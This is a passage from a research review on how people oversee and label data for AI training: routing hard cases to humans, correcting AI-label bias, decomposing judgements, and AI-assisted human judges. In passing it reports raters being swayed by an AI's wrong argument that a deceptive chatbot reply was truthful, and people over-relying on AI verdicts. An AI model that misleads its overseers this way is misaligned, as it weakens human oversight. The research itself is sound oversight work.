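In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of comparisons, and AI models labelled a larger set, guided by similar human-checked examples in their prompts. A reward model was then trained on the AI labels and tested on the human ones. For every test comparison it got wrong, the algorithm retrieved up to eight similar cases for the AI models to label next. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

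The second stage involved no people. The best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining comparisons, and AI models judged those where it disagreed with the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, provided another check. About 26 million comparisons remained. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

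In a smaller, single-round experiment, selection by AI models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points over a starting model, while selection by people raised it by 2.3. Putting human-checked examples into the AI models' prompts added 0.9 points to the result of AI selection alone, and this takes almost no extra effort once the examples exist.

The gain from human labels depended heavily on how annotators worked. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain raised it by 1.1, and those who followed the full procedure raised it by 3.2. Under the full procedure, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and could consult AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. Other researchers give human judges a related form of help, AI-written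 critiques.

An unaided human label may therefore be worth little more than an AI label on this kind of material. The $1.30 estimate doesn't distinguish quick opinions from checked ones, and a team that paid for thousands of quick opinions could wrongly conclude that people add nothing.

### A limit on the error rate

Unlike RLTHF, HyPER and the Skywork pipeline, *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee about how many wrong labels remain. The guarantee applies to a system with three labellers: a fast AI model, a slower model that reasons at length, and a person.

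Each case gets an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, based, for example, on the probability the fast model assigned to the words of its own answer. The fast model labels cases below a first threshold, the slow model labels those between the first threshold and a higher second one, and a person labels the rest. Raising either threshold saves money but allows more errors.

To set the thresholds, the team draws a random calibration sample and gets human labels for most or all of it. For each pair of thresholds, the algorithm counts how many errors the system would have made and adds a margin for chance:

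upper limit = observed error rate + 1.645 × s / √m

Here m is the size of the sample, s is the standard deviation of the errors, and 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The algorithm discards every pair of thresholds whose upper limit on error exceeds what the team will tolerate, then picks the cheapest remaining pair.

Suppose the team tolerates a 5% error rate and has human labels for 500 cases. If a pair of thresholds leads to 15 errors, the observed rate is 3% and the upper limit is about 4.3%, so the pair passes. With 20 errors, the upper limit is about 5.4%, so the pair fails even though its observed rate is 4%.

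On a set of mathematics problems, this cut labelling costs by 78.5% with an average error of 4.0%. The savings ranged from 46% on logic puzzles to 86% on programming tasks. The error on the mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points across 100 repeats, so some test sets probably came out above 5%. The guarantee applies to the underlying error rate, which a small test set can exceed by chance.

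No people took part. The benchmarks' official answers stood in for human labels, and Zeng and colleagues counted each human label as 32,768 tokens (pieces of text), the most the slow model could write. At the price Banerjee and colleagues paid for their judge's output, that is about two cents. A more realistic price for human labels would make the percentage saved on new cases somewhat larger. But the reported saving leaves out the human labels for the calibration sample, which could matter a lot for a small job.

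The guarantee limits how often the system's label differs from the one a person would have given. This is useful for mathematics, where there is one right answer, but when two careful people agree on only 60% of summaries, a 5% limit measured against one of them doesn't mean much. Like Nayebi's agreement criterion, the limit also concerns an average, which rare but serious errors barely change. The guarantee holds only for new cases like those in the calibration sample, and a policy in training keeps producing different ones.

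### Why splitting the money failed and routing worked

Xu and colleagues' 6% of labels, about 9,700, would have cost nearly the same as Banerjee and colleagues' $13,000 tier. The two teams meant different things by mixing human and AI data, and one found that it was worse than using one source, while the other found that it was better than using either source alone.

In Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures, the human and synthetic examples had different prompts and answers, and nobody used human labels to correct AI ones. Any systematic bias in the AI judge therefore remained in the synthetic examples. In RLTHF and HyPER, people and AI models labelled comparisons from the same pool, so a person's label could replace an AI's where the AI was likely to be wrong. RLTHF also gave the human labels extra weight. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing whether a small amount of targeted human data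 could raise the limit on what synthetic data can achieve.

The evidence for routing still has gaps, as a comparison of the studies' human labels and scoring shows:

| Study | Source of the human labels | How the researchers scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Existing public datasets | An AI judge |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing datasets, after a model reversed 20% to 25% of the labels | Agreement with those labels, and an AI judge |
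| Miranda and colleagues | New labels from crowdworkers, plus existing datasets | RewardBench and other benchmarks |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | New labels from annotators with search engines and AI tools | Seven reward-model benchmarks |
| Zeng and colleagues | None; benchmark answers stood in for people | Agreement with the same answers |

It is somewhat reassuring that both teams that collected new labels found that people improved on AI labels, but neither reported as large a reduction in human labelling as RLTHF did. In Miranda and colleagues' best-documented case, people gave more than a third of the labels. It seems safer to expect a reduction of around 60% than one of 94%, at least until someone runs RLTHF with real raters.

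### Using people to measure the AI's bias

Developers can also use people's labels to estimate how far the AI's labels are off, then subtract the difference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for training in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels doesn't generally correct the AI's biases.

For example, suppose an AI judge prefers a new chatbot to an old one in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. People label a random sample of 1,000 of these. On that sample, the AI prefers the new chatbot 61% of the time and people 54%. The AI therefore overstates the preference for the new chatbot by about 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%.

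One of Xia and colleagues' methods does the same with the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = loss on all AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, on the human-labelled pairs)

If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to the ones that resemble the answers in the AI-labelled data. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods did better than simple mixtures and came close to training on all the available clean labels. Some of these tests used another model in place of people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar results for image generators, and found that the correction helped most when the AI labels were furthest from people's preferences.

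How much this saves depends on how often the AI and people agree. In the example, if they disagree on 15% of comparisons, a standard calculation shows that the 1,000 human labels give as much precision as about 1,700 would without the AI. If they disagree on 25%, roughly GPT-4o's rate on Xu and colleagues' first dataset, the simple correction is no more precise than ignoring the AI. Giving the AI labels about half weight would then provide a modest gain, equivalent to having about 1,300 human labels.

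This use of human labels partly conflicts with routing, because measuring the AI's bias requires labels on a representative sample and routing selects an unrepresentative one. If all 1,000 labels came from cases where the AI looked wrong, the estimate would overstate its bias on the other cases. A team that wants to do both could reserve part of its labelling budget for randomly chosen cases. It could also use those labels to calibrate HyPAC's thresholds and catch the consistent errors that RLTHF's ranking misses.

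### Whose preferences the labels represent

A routing method that cuts the average error may still leave some people badly represented, because an AI predicts some people's preferences better than others'. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a method that accounts for this difference when dividing a small number of human labels among people.

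An AI model first predicts what each person would prefer in each comparison, using a short profile of that person. Several stronger models make their own predictions. WAPA uses the stronger models' average, μ, to estimate the error in the first model's prediction, p:

expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the first model gives answer A an 80% chance and the others average 30%, the expected error is 0.46. If the others also give it 80%, the expected error is 0.16. A rule based only on the first model's uncertainty would treat the two cases alike, but WAPA would select the case where the models disagree for labelling.

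The method then multiplies the expected error by two weights. The first is a fixed priority for any group the developer wants to serve most, such as the students who will use a tutoring system. The second is larger for people whose preferences the labels currently represent less accurately. At the main setting, the same improvement counts about 59% more for someone whose representation scores 0.75 out of 1 than for someone at 0.85. Each time WAPA selects a question for someone, their estimated score rises and their second weight falls, so the next question may go to someone else.

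Ding and colleagues gave each method human labels for 20% of the comparisons and used the AI's predictions for the rest. Models trained on WAPA's choices recovered 75% to 86% of the average accuracy gap between training on AI labels alone and training on all the true labels. The best competing method recovered 50% to 59%. The gap was small, though, so WAPA's lead was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy.

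When the labels were chosen, doubling the weight of a designated 10% of people, with no extra weight for the badly represented, gave that 10% more than a third of the labels and raised their score by 9 to 10 points. It also lowered the scores of the average person and of the worst-represented. Adding a strong weight for the badly represented limited these losses.

Most of these differences disappeared after training. In the two populations where Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the weights, each measure of the trained model's accuracy varied by at most 0.13 points. The choice between WAPA and simpler methods made a bigger difference, with WAPA scoring at least 0.37 points higher than random choice. In these experiments, finding the AI's errors mattered more than deciding whose errors to correct first. This may not hold where groups differ more sharply or where the AI is much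 worse at predicting one of them.

WAPA shares a weakness with RLTHF. If all the models have learned the same mistaken stereotype about a group, they will make the same predictions with high confidence and the expected error will be low, so people in that group will rarely get to correct it.

The "people" in the training experiments were also written profiles with synthetic preferences, and Ding and colleagues simulated labelling by revealing stored answers. In a small follow-up, 13 human raters ranked answers by how well they suited a profile. On average, they ranked WAPA's model about as high as the model trained on all the labels, but they put the latter first more often (38% of the time against 27%). Because the raters were judging for a described person, their rankings don't show whether real members of a poorly represented group would be more satisfied with the result.

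## Experiments on breaking hard judgements into easier ones

When an AI's label looks doubtful, routing passes the case to a person, who may find it just as hard. Decomposition tries to make such cases easier by splitting one hard judgement into several smaller ones. In the main experiment on chatbot answers, it raised people's accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%, which roughly doubles the information in each label. Decomposition helps less when the parts are still hard to judge, or when the fault is in how the parts fit together.

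### Reading, remembering and weighing

Suppose someone asks two chatbots what to plant in a small garden, and each answers in ten sentences. To decide which answer is better, a rater has to read both, remember the first while reading the second, find where they differ and judge how much each difference matters. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters of long texts may skip parts, forget what they have read or fail to compare every point. Technical answers also contain unfamiliar terms and facts that need checking.

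In 1975, J. Scott Armstrong and two co-authors studied the decomposition principle, which is that people often judge a problem more accurately when they consider its parts one at a time. The advantage is clearest when people are unsure. The principle assumes that people can judge the parts separately and that a person or a formula can combine the results correctly. Bowkis and colleagues add that each part must be easier to judge than the whole, and say that how far this holds for the hardest tasks in alignment research is an open question.

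### How DxHF takes two answers apart

DxHF is an interface for comparing two chatbot answers. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping to the original words as far as possible. For example, it turns a sentence about an actor's other work into separate claims that he has written two short films and that he has directed two.
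2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in a fainter grey.
3. The program links claims with similar meanings across the two answers and labels each link with a keyword, such as "Spring".
4. The rater reads down the two lists. Hovering over a claim or keyword highlights the matching claims, and the rater then picks the better answer.

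The rater can still read the full answers, and the claims stay in their original order unless the rater sorts them by relevance. The rater has to combine the claims into a verdict without a formula.

### Simulated annotators

Shi, Cheng and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated annotators, using 50 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences. A language model scored the helpfulness of each whole answer, or of each claim in it, from 0 to 1. The simulated annotator chose between the answers using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores multiplied by a reliability number, β. With β below 2, every version of decomposition beat scoring the whole answers. The version that also used relevance and links was the most accurate at every level of β. The gains from decomposition levelled off once β passed 3.

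The apparent benefit for unreliable annotators may come partly from how the claim scores are combined. The paper describes the combined scores as averages, but its formula adds them up. Suppose answers A and B make ten claims each, and each of A's claims scores 0.1 higher than the matching claim in B. A then leads by 0.1 on average but by 1 in total. At β = 1, using the total instead of the average raises the chance of choosing A from 52% to 73%, although the individual judgements are no more accurate. A sum also favours answers that make more claims.

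### The experiment with people

For the more informative main study, Shi, Cheng and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Each person compared ten pairs of answers, five with DxHF and five with an ordinary display, and the order of the displays varied. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the preference in Anthropic's dataset.

Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it (p = 0.03). Among the 138 participants who did not report complete certainty, the gain rose to 6.4 percentage points. This fits the idea that decomposition helps most when people are unsure. But people rated their certainty after using each display, so DxHF may also have changed who counted as uncertain.

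DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison. Some participants found the extra information distracting, and several said they would use DxHF for complicated questions and the ordinary display for simple ones.

A smaller study with 36 people tested DxHF's features. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the relevance shading. Each figure comes from only 108 comparisons, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

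The main study used only ten pairs of answers, so a few unusual pairs could have changed the result. It also excluded questions that called for professional knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. The experiment therefore shows that decomposition can help with everyday answers of at least five sentences, but it provides no evidence about technical work.

### Whether slower feedback pays

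Whether the gain in accuracy makes up for the extra 18 seconds depends on how long a comparison takes without DxHF. The times in this table are illustrative, and the accuracies come from the main study. The bits measure how much information the labels give about which answer is better, assuming that all comparisons are equally hard and that errors are independent.

| Seconds per comparison without DxHF | Correct judgements per hour without DxHF | Correct judgements per hour with DxHF | Bits per hour without DxHF | Bits per hour with DxHF |
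|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74 | 50 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 37 | 31 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 18 | 17 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

DxHF yields fewer correct judgements than ordinary comparison in the same amount of time, unless an ordinary comparison takes nearly four minutes. People finished 95% of the comparisons in under 200 seconds, so the tool almost certainly isn't worth using if the goal is to collect as many correct judgements as possible.

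Counting correct judgements is misleading, though, because it rewards guessing. Someone who picks an answer at random every ten seconds makes about 180 correct judgements an hour but provides no information about which answers are better. A label at 61.6% accuracy carries about 0.039 bits of information, and one at 66.3% carries about 0.078. DxHF therefore yields more information per hour than ordinary comparisons if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds, which seems likely for answers of this length.

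That conclusion depends on an uncertain gain. If the true improvement were 2 points instead of 4.7, an ordinary comparison would have to take at least about 47 seconds for DxHF to be worthwhile. Shared errors could weaken the case further. The program fades the same claims for every rater, so if it fades an important one, many raters may miss it. Shi, Cheng and colleagues found that people's answers varied less with DxHF, which could mean that they noticed more of the important claims or that the tool steered them all the same way.

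### Summaries of summaries

Decomposition can save far more time when the material is very long. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an early large experiment, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarized each one. The model then summarized several of those summaries joined together, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

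People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which could be a section of the book or a set of earlier summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting each judgement or example from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

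To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular new books in full and rated summaries of it. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 and more than 15% 5 out of 7. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and many read like a list of events.

Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any single step. A mistake in a section's summary passes into the next summary, where a rater who sees only the summaries can't catch it. Training on all levels did no better than training on the first group of sections and their combined summary. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors from lower levels made the higher levels harder to learn.

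### When the parts are still hard

Recent studies with human judges suggest that small parts of a hard judgement aren't always easy to judge. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check single sentences from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Checking one sentence can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds. A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers, and about four in five of these contained an error that the researchers had planted.

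Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. They must have misjudged at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they also got every sound sentence wrong. Their accuracy later rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI systems, but that is more AI assistance than decomposition. No one in the study judged whole reports, so the results can't show whether splitting them up helped.

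Experts also had low agreement when they checked individual news claims in *NewsBench* (2026). Their agreement on the main test set was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

People did much better at judging the steps of AI agents that operate a computer. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), they judged what each step was trying to achieve, whether that was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the goal. Human judgements scored 95.4 out of 100 on average for agreement with the reference labels, compared with 82.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best AI judge. People were weakest on feasibility, scoring 91.6. A goal may look impossible until a later step opens the right menu, so a judge who sees only one step doesn't have enough information.

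These studies used different tasks and measures, but the pattern makes sense because a person can see whether a click opened a menu, while checking one sentence about public health may require reading a dozen papers.

### Ten parts at 95% accuracy

Even reliable judgements of the parts can lead to an unreliable verdict on the whole. Suppose a safety plan has ten parts and a reviewer judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

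0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the reviewer makes at least one mistake in about 40% of plans. A reviewer who rejects any plan with an apparent flaw will reject about 40% of the plans whose ten parts are all sound. To get all ten parts right 95% of the time, the reviewer would need about 99.5% accuracy on each part.

If three people judge each part independently and the majority decides, accuracy on each part rises to about 99.3% and the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 93%. This takes 30 judgements instead of ten.

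How much the errors matter depends on how the judgements combine into a verdict. If the verdict requires only that most of the ten judgements are right, the verdict will almost never be wrong. Comparing two chatbot answers is often closer to this case, because misjudging one claim seldom changes which answer is judged better. Checking a mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof.

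Several pieces of evidence are more likely to all be misleading if their errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that an AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases. But if the papers all relied on the same assumption, and that assumption had a 20% chance of being false, they could all be misleading one time in five.

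Existing decomposition methods mostly treat recombining the parts as simple. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these methods therefore can't yet assess the safety of an AI system from a large body of related evidence. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, has the same difficulty. Picking out a few key papers would reduce the number of connections between pieces of evidence, but people would then have to trust whoever picked them, possibly an AI.

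### What splitting loses

Claim extraction can introduce mistakes. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes the evidence on splitting claims as mixed, because the added noise can offset the gains in accuracy and make later checks harder. None of the work it covers provides a test for whether a set of smaller claims preserves the truth of the original. Huang and colleagues kept whole sentences for this reason, and rejected a sentence if any part of it was wrong or uncertain.

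A well-supported claim can also look unsupported when a program takes it out of context. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, includes a step that searches earlier sentences and sections for the sources behind claims that have no citation of their own.

The book summaries contained a similar error. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but Wu and colleagues had given the model only the passage and summaries of earlier sections, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

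A statement can be misleading even when every part of it is correct. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence suggesting that John left Marilyn because of a fight. If he had already decided to leave, the suggestion is false even if both events happened. Splitting the sentence into "they had a fight" and "John left Marilyn" gives two true claims and leaves out the misleading connection between them.

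Omissions are harder still, because there is no claim for the rater to mark as wrong. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts from news articles survived a discussion between AI models. It reports that even when many facts survived, losing a caveat or counterevidence could make them misleading. DxHF might help a little, because a claim with no link to the other answer could alert the rater to an omission, but it can't help if both answers leave out the same thing.

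Other qualities can only be judged from the whole text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests AI judges on documents that average more than 9,000 tokens, including on organization and consistency between sections. Two sections can each look fine alone but recommend opposite things. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds up through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so the summary of the book misses the main theme. Shi, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF isn't suitable for judging coherence, tone or style, and one of their participants warned that people might stop reading the answers as a whole.

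A simple precaution would be to also ask a rater whether the parts fit together and what is missing. This adds back some of the work that decomposition was meant to save, but a rater who has already checked the parts may find this last judgement easier.

### Labelling only the easier cases

A different approach is called easy-to-hard generalization. People label only cases they can judge well, and developers rely on the model to apply what it learns to harder cases, without breaking those cases into parts.

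In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether supervision on easy problems generalizes to hard ones, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They supplied solutions for levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, which they treated as hard. Their main idea was that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a reward model might generalize better than a model that solves problems. They trained reward models to judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Judging each step is a kind of decomposition, since a hard problem may consist of many familiar steps.

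The reward model could then score many attempts at the same problem and give the better ones more weight in a vote, or it could provide the reward for further training. With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a test set that covered all five levels. An ordinary majority vote over 256 attempts by a similar model reached 46.0%. With further training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the best model of that size trained only to imitate solutions from every level.

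AI models wrote the example solutions in this experiment, so the human supervision was partly simulated. The results still suggest that labels on easy cases can sometimes be useful well beyond those cases.

### When easy labels don't carry over

Later results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated each question's difficulty by how thousands of language models did on it. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. As the gap between the training and test levels grew, the benefit of training shrank, and some models did worse than before training.

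Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers, so their result doesn't refute Sun and colleagues. But they also found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with what was hard for models. When people divide problems into easy and hard, the "hard" group may include many that are easy for a model, which would make generalization look better than it is. How hard a problem is for people still matters for human feedback, because it determines which cases they can label reliably.

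Two studies of reinforcement learning on mathematics also found limits to how much training on easy problems helps with hard ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on the two easiest levels improved results on the third, but in one test accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3%. *POPE* (2026) mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones. On the hard problems, the model at first improved faster than a model trained on those alone, but it levelled off at a lower score.

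Models seem to handle harder problems better when difficulty rises gradually and the training data shows intermediate steps. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that repeatedly train on their own answers to slightly harder problems. This failed for multiplication when the training data gave only the answers, but worked when it also showed the steps. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that examples with written reasoning helped models handle harder versions of two puzzles. If this carries over to human feedback, labelling the steps of an easy case might work better than labelling only its outcome.

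Real cases have further complications that tidy benchmarks leave out. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use labels only on easy cases, or no labels at all, under three such conditions:

- Something in the data was more noticeable to the model than the truth. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
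- Nearly all the training examples were of one kind. Most methods struggled to pick out malicious computer commands after training on mostly safe ones. The easy-to-hard method avoided this problem because it never used those examples, and it did well with a large model but poorly with a small one.
- Some questions had no correct answer. The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics.

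The easy-to-hard method was a simple classifier that took a model's internal activity as input and was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. A reward model trained on more varied labels might do better. Still, the political statements show how a method could learn the wrong distinction without anyone noticing, because developers would use it where they have no correct labels to check it against.

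Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers can't confirm that training on easier tasks has worked unless they can either predict how models generalize or judge the hard tasks some other way. The researchers suggest testing models on problems that are hard for ordinary raters but easy for experts, or on research questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended.

Checking a model against a small reserve of expert labels could at least reveal a large failure. If the model is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen hard cases, its true accuracy on such cases is probably between about 71% and 87%. At the illustrative price of $17 per expert label used earlier for choosing comparisons, the 100 labels would cost $1,700.

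## Experiments on giving human judges AI assistance

A reserve of expert labels can show that a model fails on hard cases, but someone still has to judge those cases. An AI can help by pointing out faults in an answer, gathering evidence about a claim, or debating another AI before the person decides. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked whether a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, a result researchers call complementarity. The main obstacle is over-reliance, where people accept the AI's mistakes in cases they would have judged correctly on their own.

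In most of the experiments, AI assistance made people more accurate overall. It seldom made them clearly more accurate than the AI alone, and it often made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Why help can add nothing

Suppose an AI is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A judge who always follows it is also right on 85, so the judge adds no accuracy. To do better, the judge has to overrule the AI and be right more than half the time when doing so. If the judge overrules it on ten cases and the AI was wrong on seven of them, the score rises to 85 + 7 − 3 = 89. Overruling it on ten random cases would lower the score to about 78.

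Disagreeing with the AI isn't a good enough reason to overrule it. Suppose the judge alone is right 80% of the time, the AI alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 29 cases in 100, and the AI will be right on 17 of them. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 97 of the 100 cases.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 that they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

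An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success could be explained by people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. People and models do complement each other in this way, but the benefit will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

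### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested AI assistance with fact-checking. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict as its confidence.

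The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Without help, 475 online raters averaged 75.1%, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested ten conditions, each with a separate group averaging about 72 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters without help had an accuracy of 67.3%. The only help that clearly improved accuracy was search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict, which raised it to 73.3%.

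Splitting the results by whether the AI was right explains why. When its verdict was correct, the evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but the overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that it fell to about 45% when the AI was wrong. A bonus for accurate answers didn't reduce this over-reliance on the AI.

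All the forms of help slowed raters down, and across the ten conditions raters averaged about four minutes per sentence. Giving raters evidence increased the information in each label from about 0.09 to 0.16 bits, by the measure used earlier for DxHF, which lists the claims in two answers side by side. Evidence would therefore be worthwhile unless it nearly doubled the time per label.

Jain and colleagues collected more evidence-assisted ratings from 264 people to see whether the whole system improved. Majority votes on the difficult sentences were now right 84.5% of the time, and combining them with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall. This is one of the clearest cases of complementarity on a realistic task, but it depended on routing only the difficult sentences to people. When people with help judged all the sentences, they still scored below the AI.

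Practice may explain some of that gain, since many of the 264 could have taken part before. In a later round, more experienced raters did so well alone that evidence added little. The combined system reached 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Showing these raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that works for newcomers may therefore need to change, or stop, as they improve. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure success, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

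Evidence doesn't always protect people from an AI's mistakes. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants saw long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. Their confidence in the answers rose after checking, even when the answers were wrong. Knowing the AI's conclusion beforehand may have shaped what they looked for, which would fit Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence worked best without a verdict.

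### Suggested answers from newer models

Later experiments covered more kinds of task but found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The model scored 68.9%, and the raters' majority answer scored 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to tell whether the 0.4-point gain was real.

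On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident, raters also saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. The help raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Raters tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

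The same researchers tried having the model divide each question into smaller ones and pass the doubtful ones to people. This did not help on deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model's questions were about the advice and never about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues built on this work using the safety-related cases described at the start of the report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of them, close to the 62.5% that panels of three people got without help. Sonnet and the panels often failed on different cases. On one group of household robot tasks, for instance, people correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the panel had it would have scored 78.0%.

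Other panels saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, almost the same as without help. They were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided panels on cases Sonnet got right, but on cases it got wrong their accuracy was only 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. These figures imply that picking the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or the panel had it would have scored only about 72% with help, compared with 78% without it.

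In one of these cases, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters correctly called this reply deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included both the right answer and a plausible but wrong argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw them chose the wrong argument.

A second form of help used Gemini 3 Flash to split each case into subtasks and fill in the answers it was confident about. It often filled in nearly everything, so people mostly reviewed its work. Panels with this help scored 64.5%, about one percentage point above Gemini alone, but they caught far fewer of its errors.

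| Form of help | Cases | People alone | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 280 sentences with low AI confidence | 67.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Conversation with the AI (Recchia and colleagues) | Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Two suggested answers (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) | 122 questions with low AI confidence | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
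| Three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | 3,957 safety-related cases, panels of three | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Subtasks with answers filled in (Shi and colleagues) | The same cases, panels of three | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

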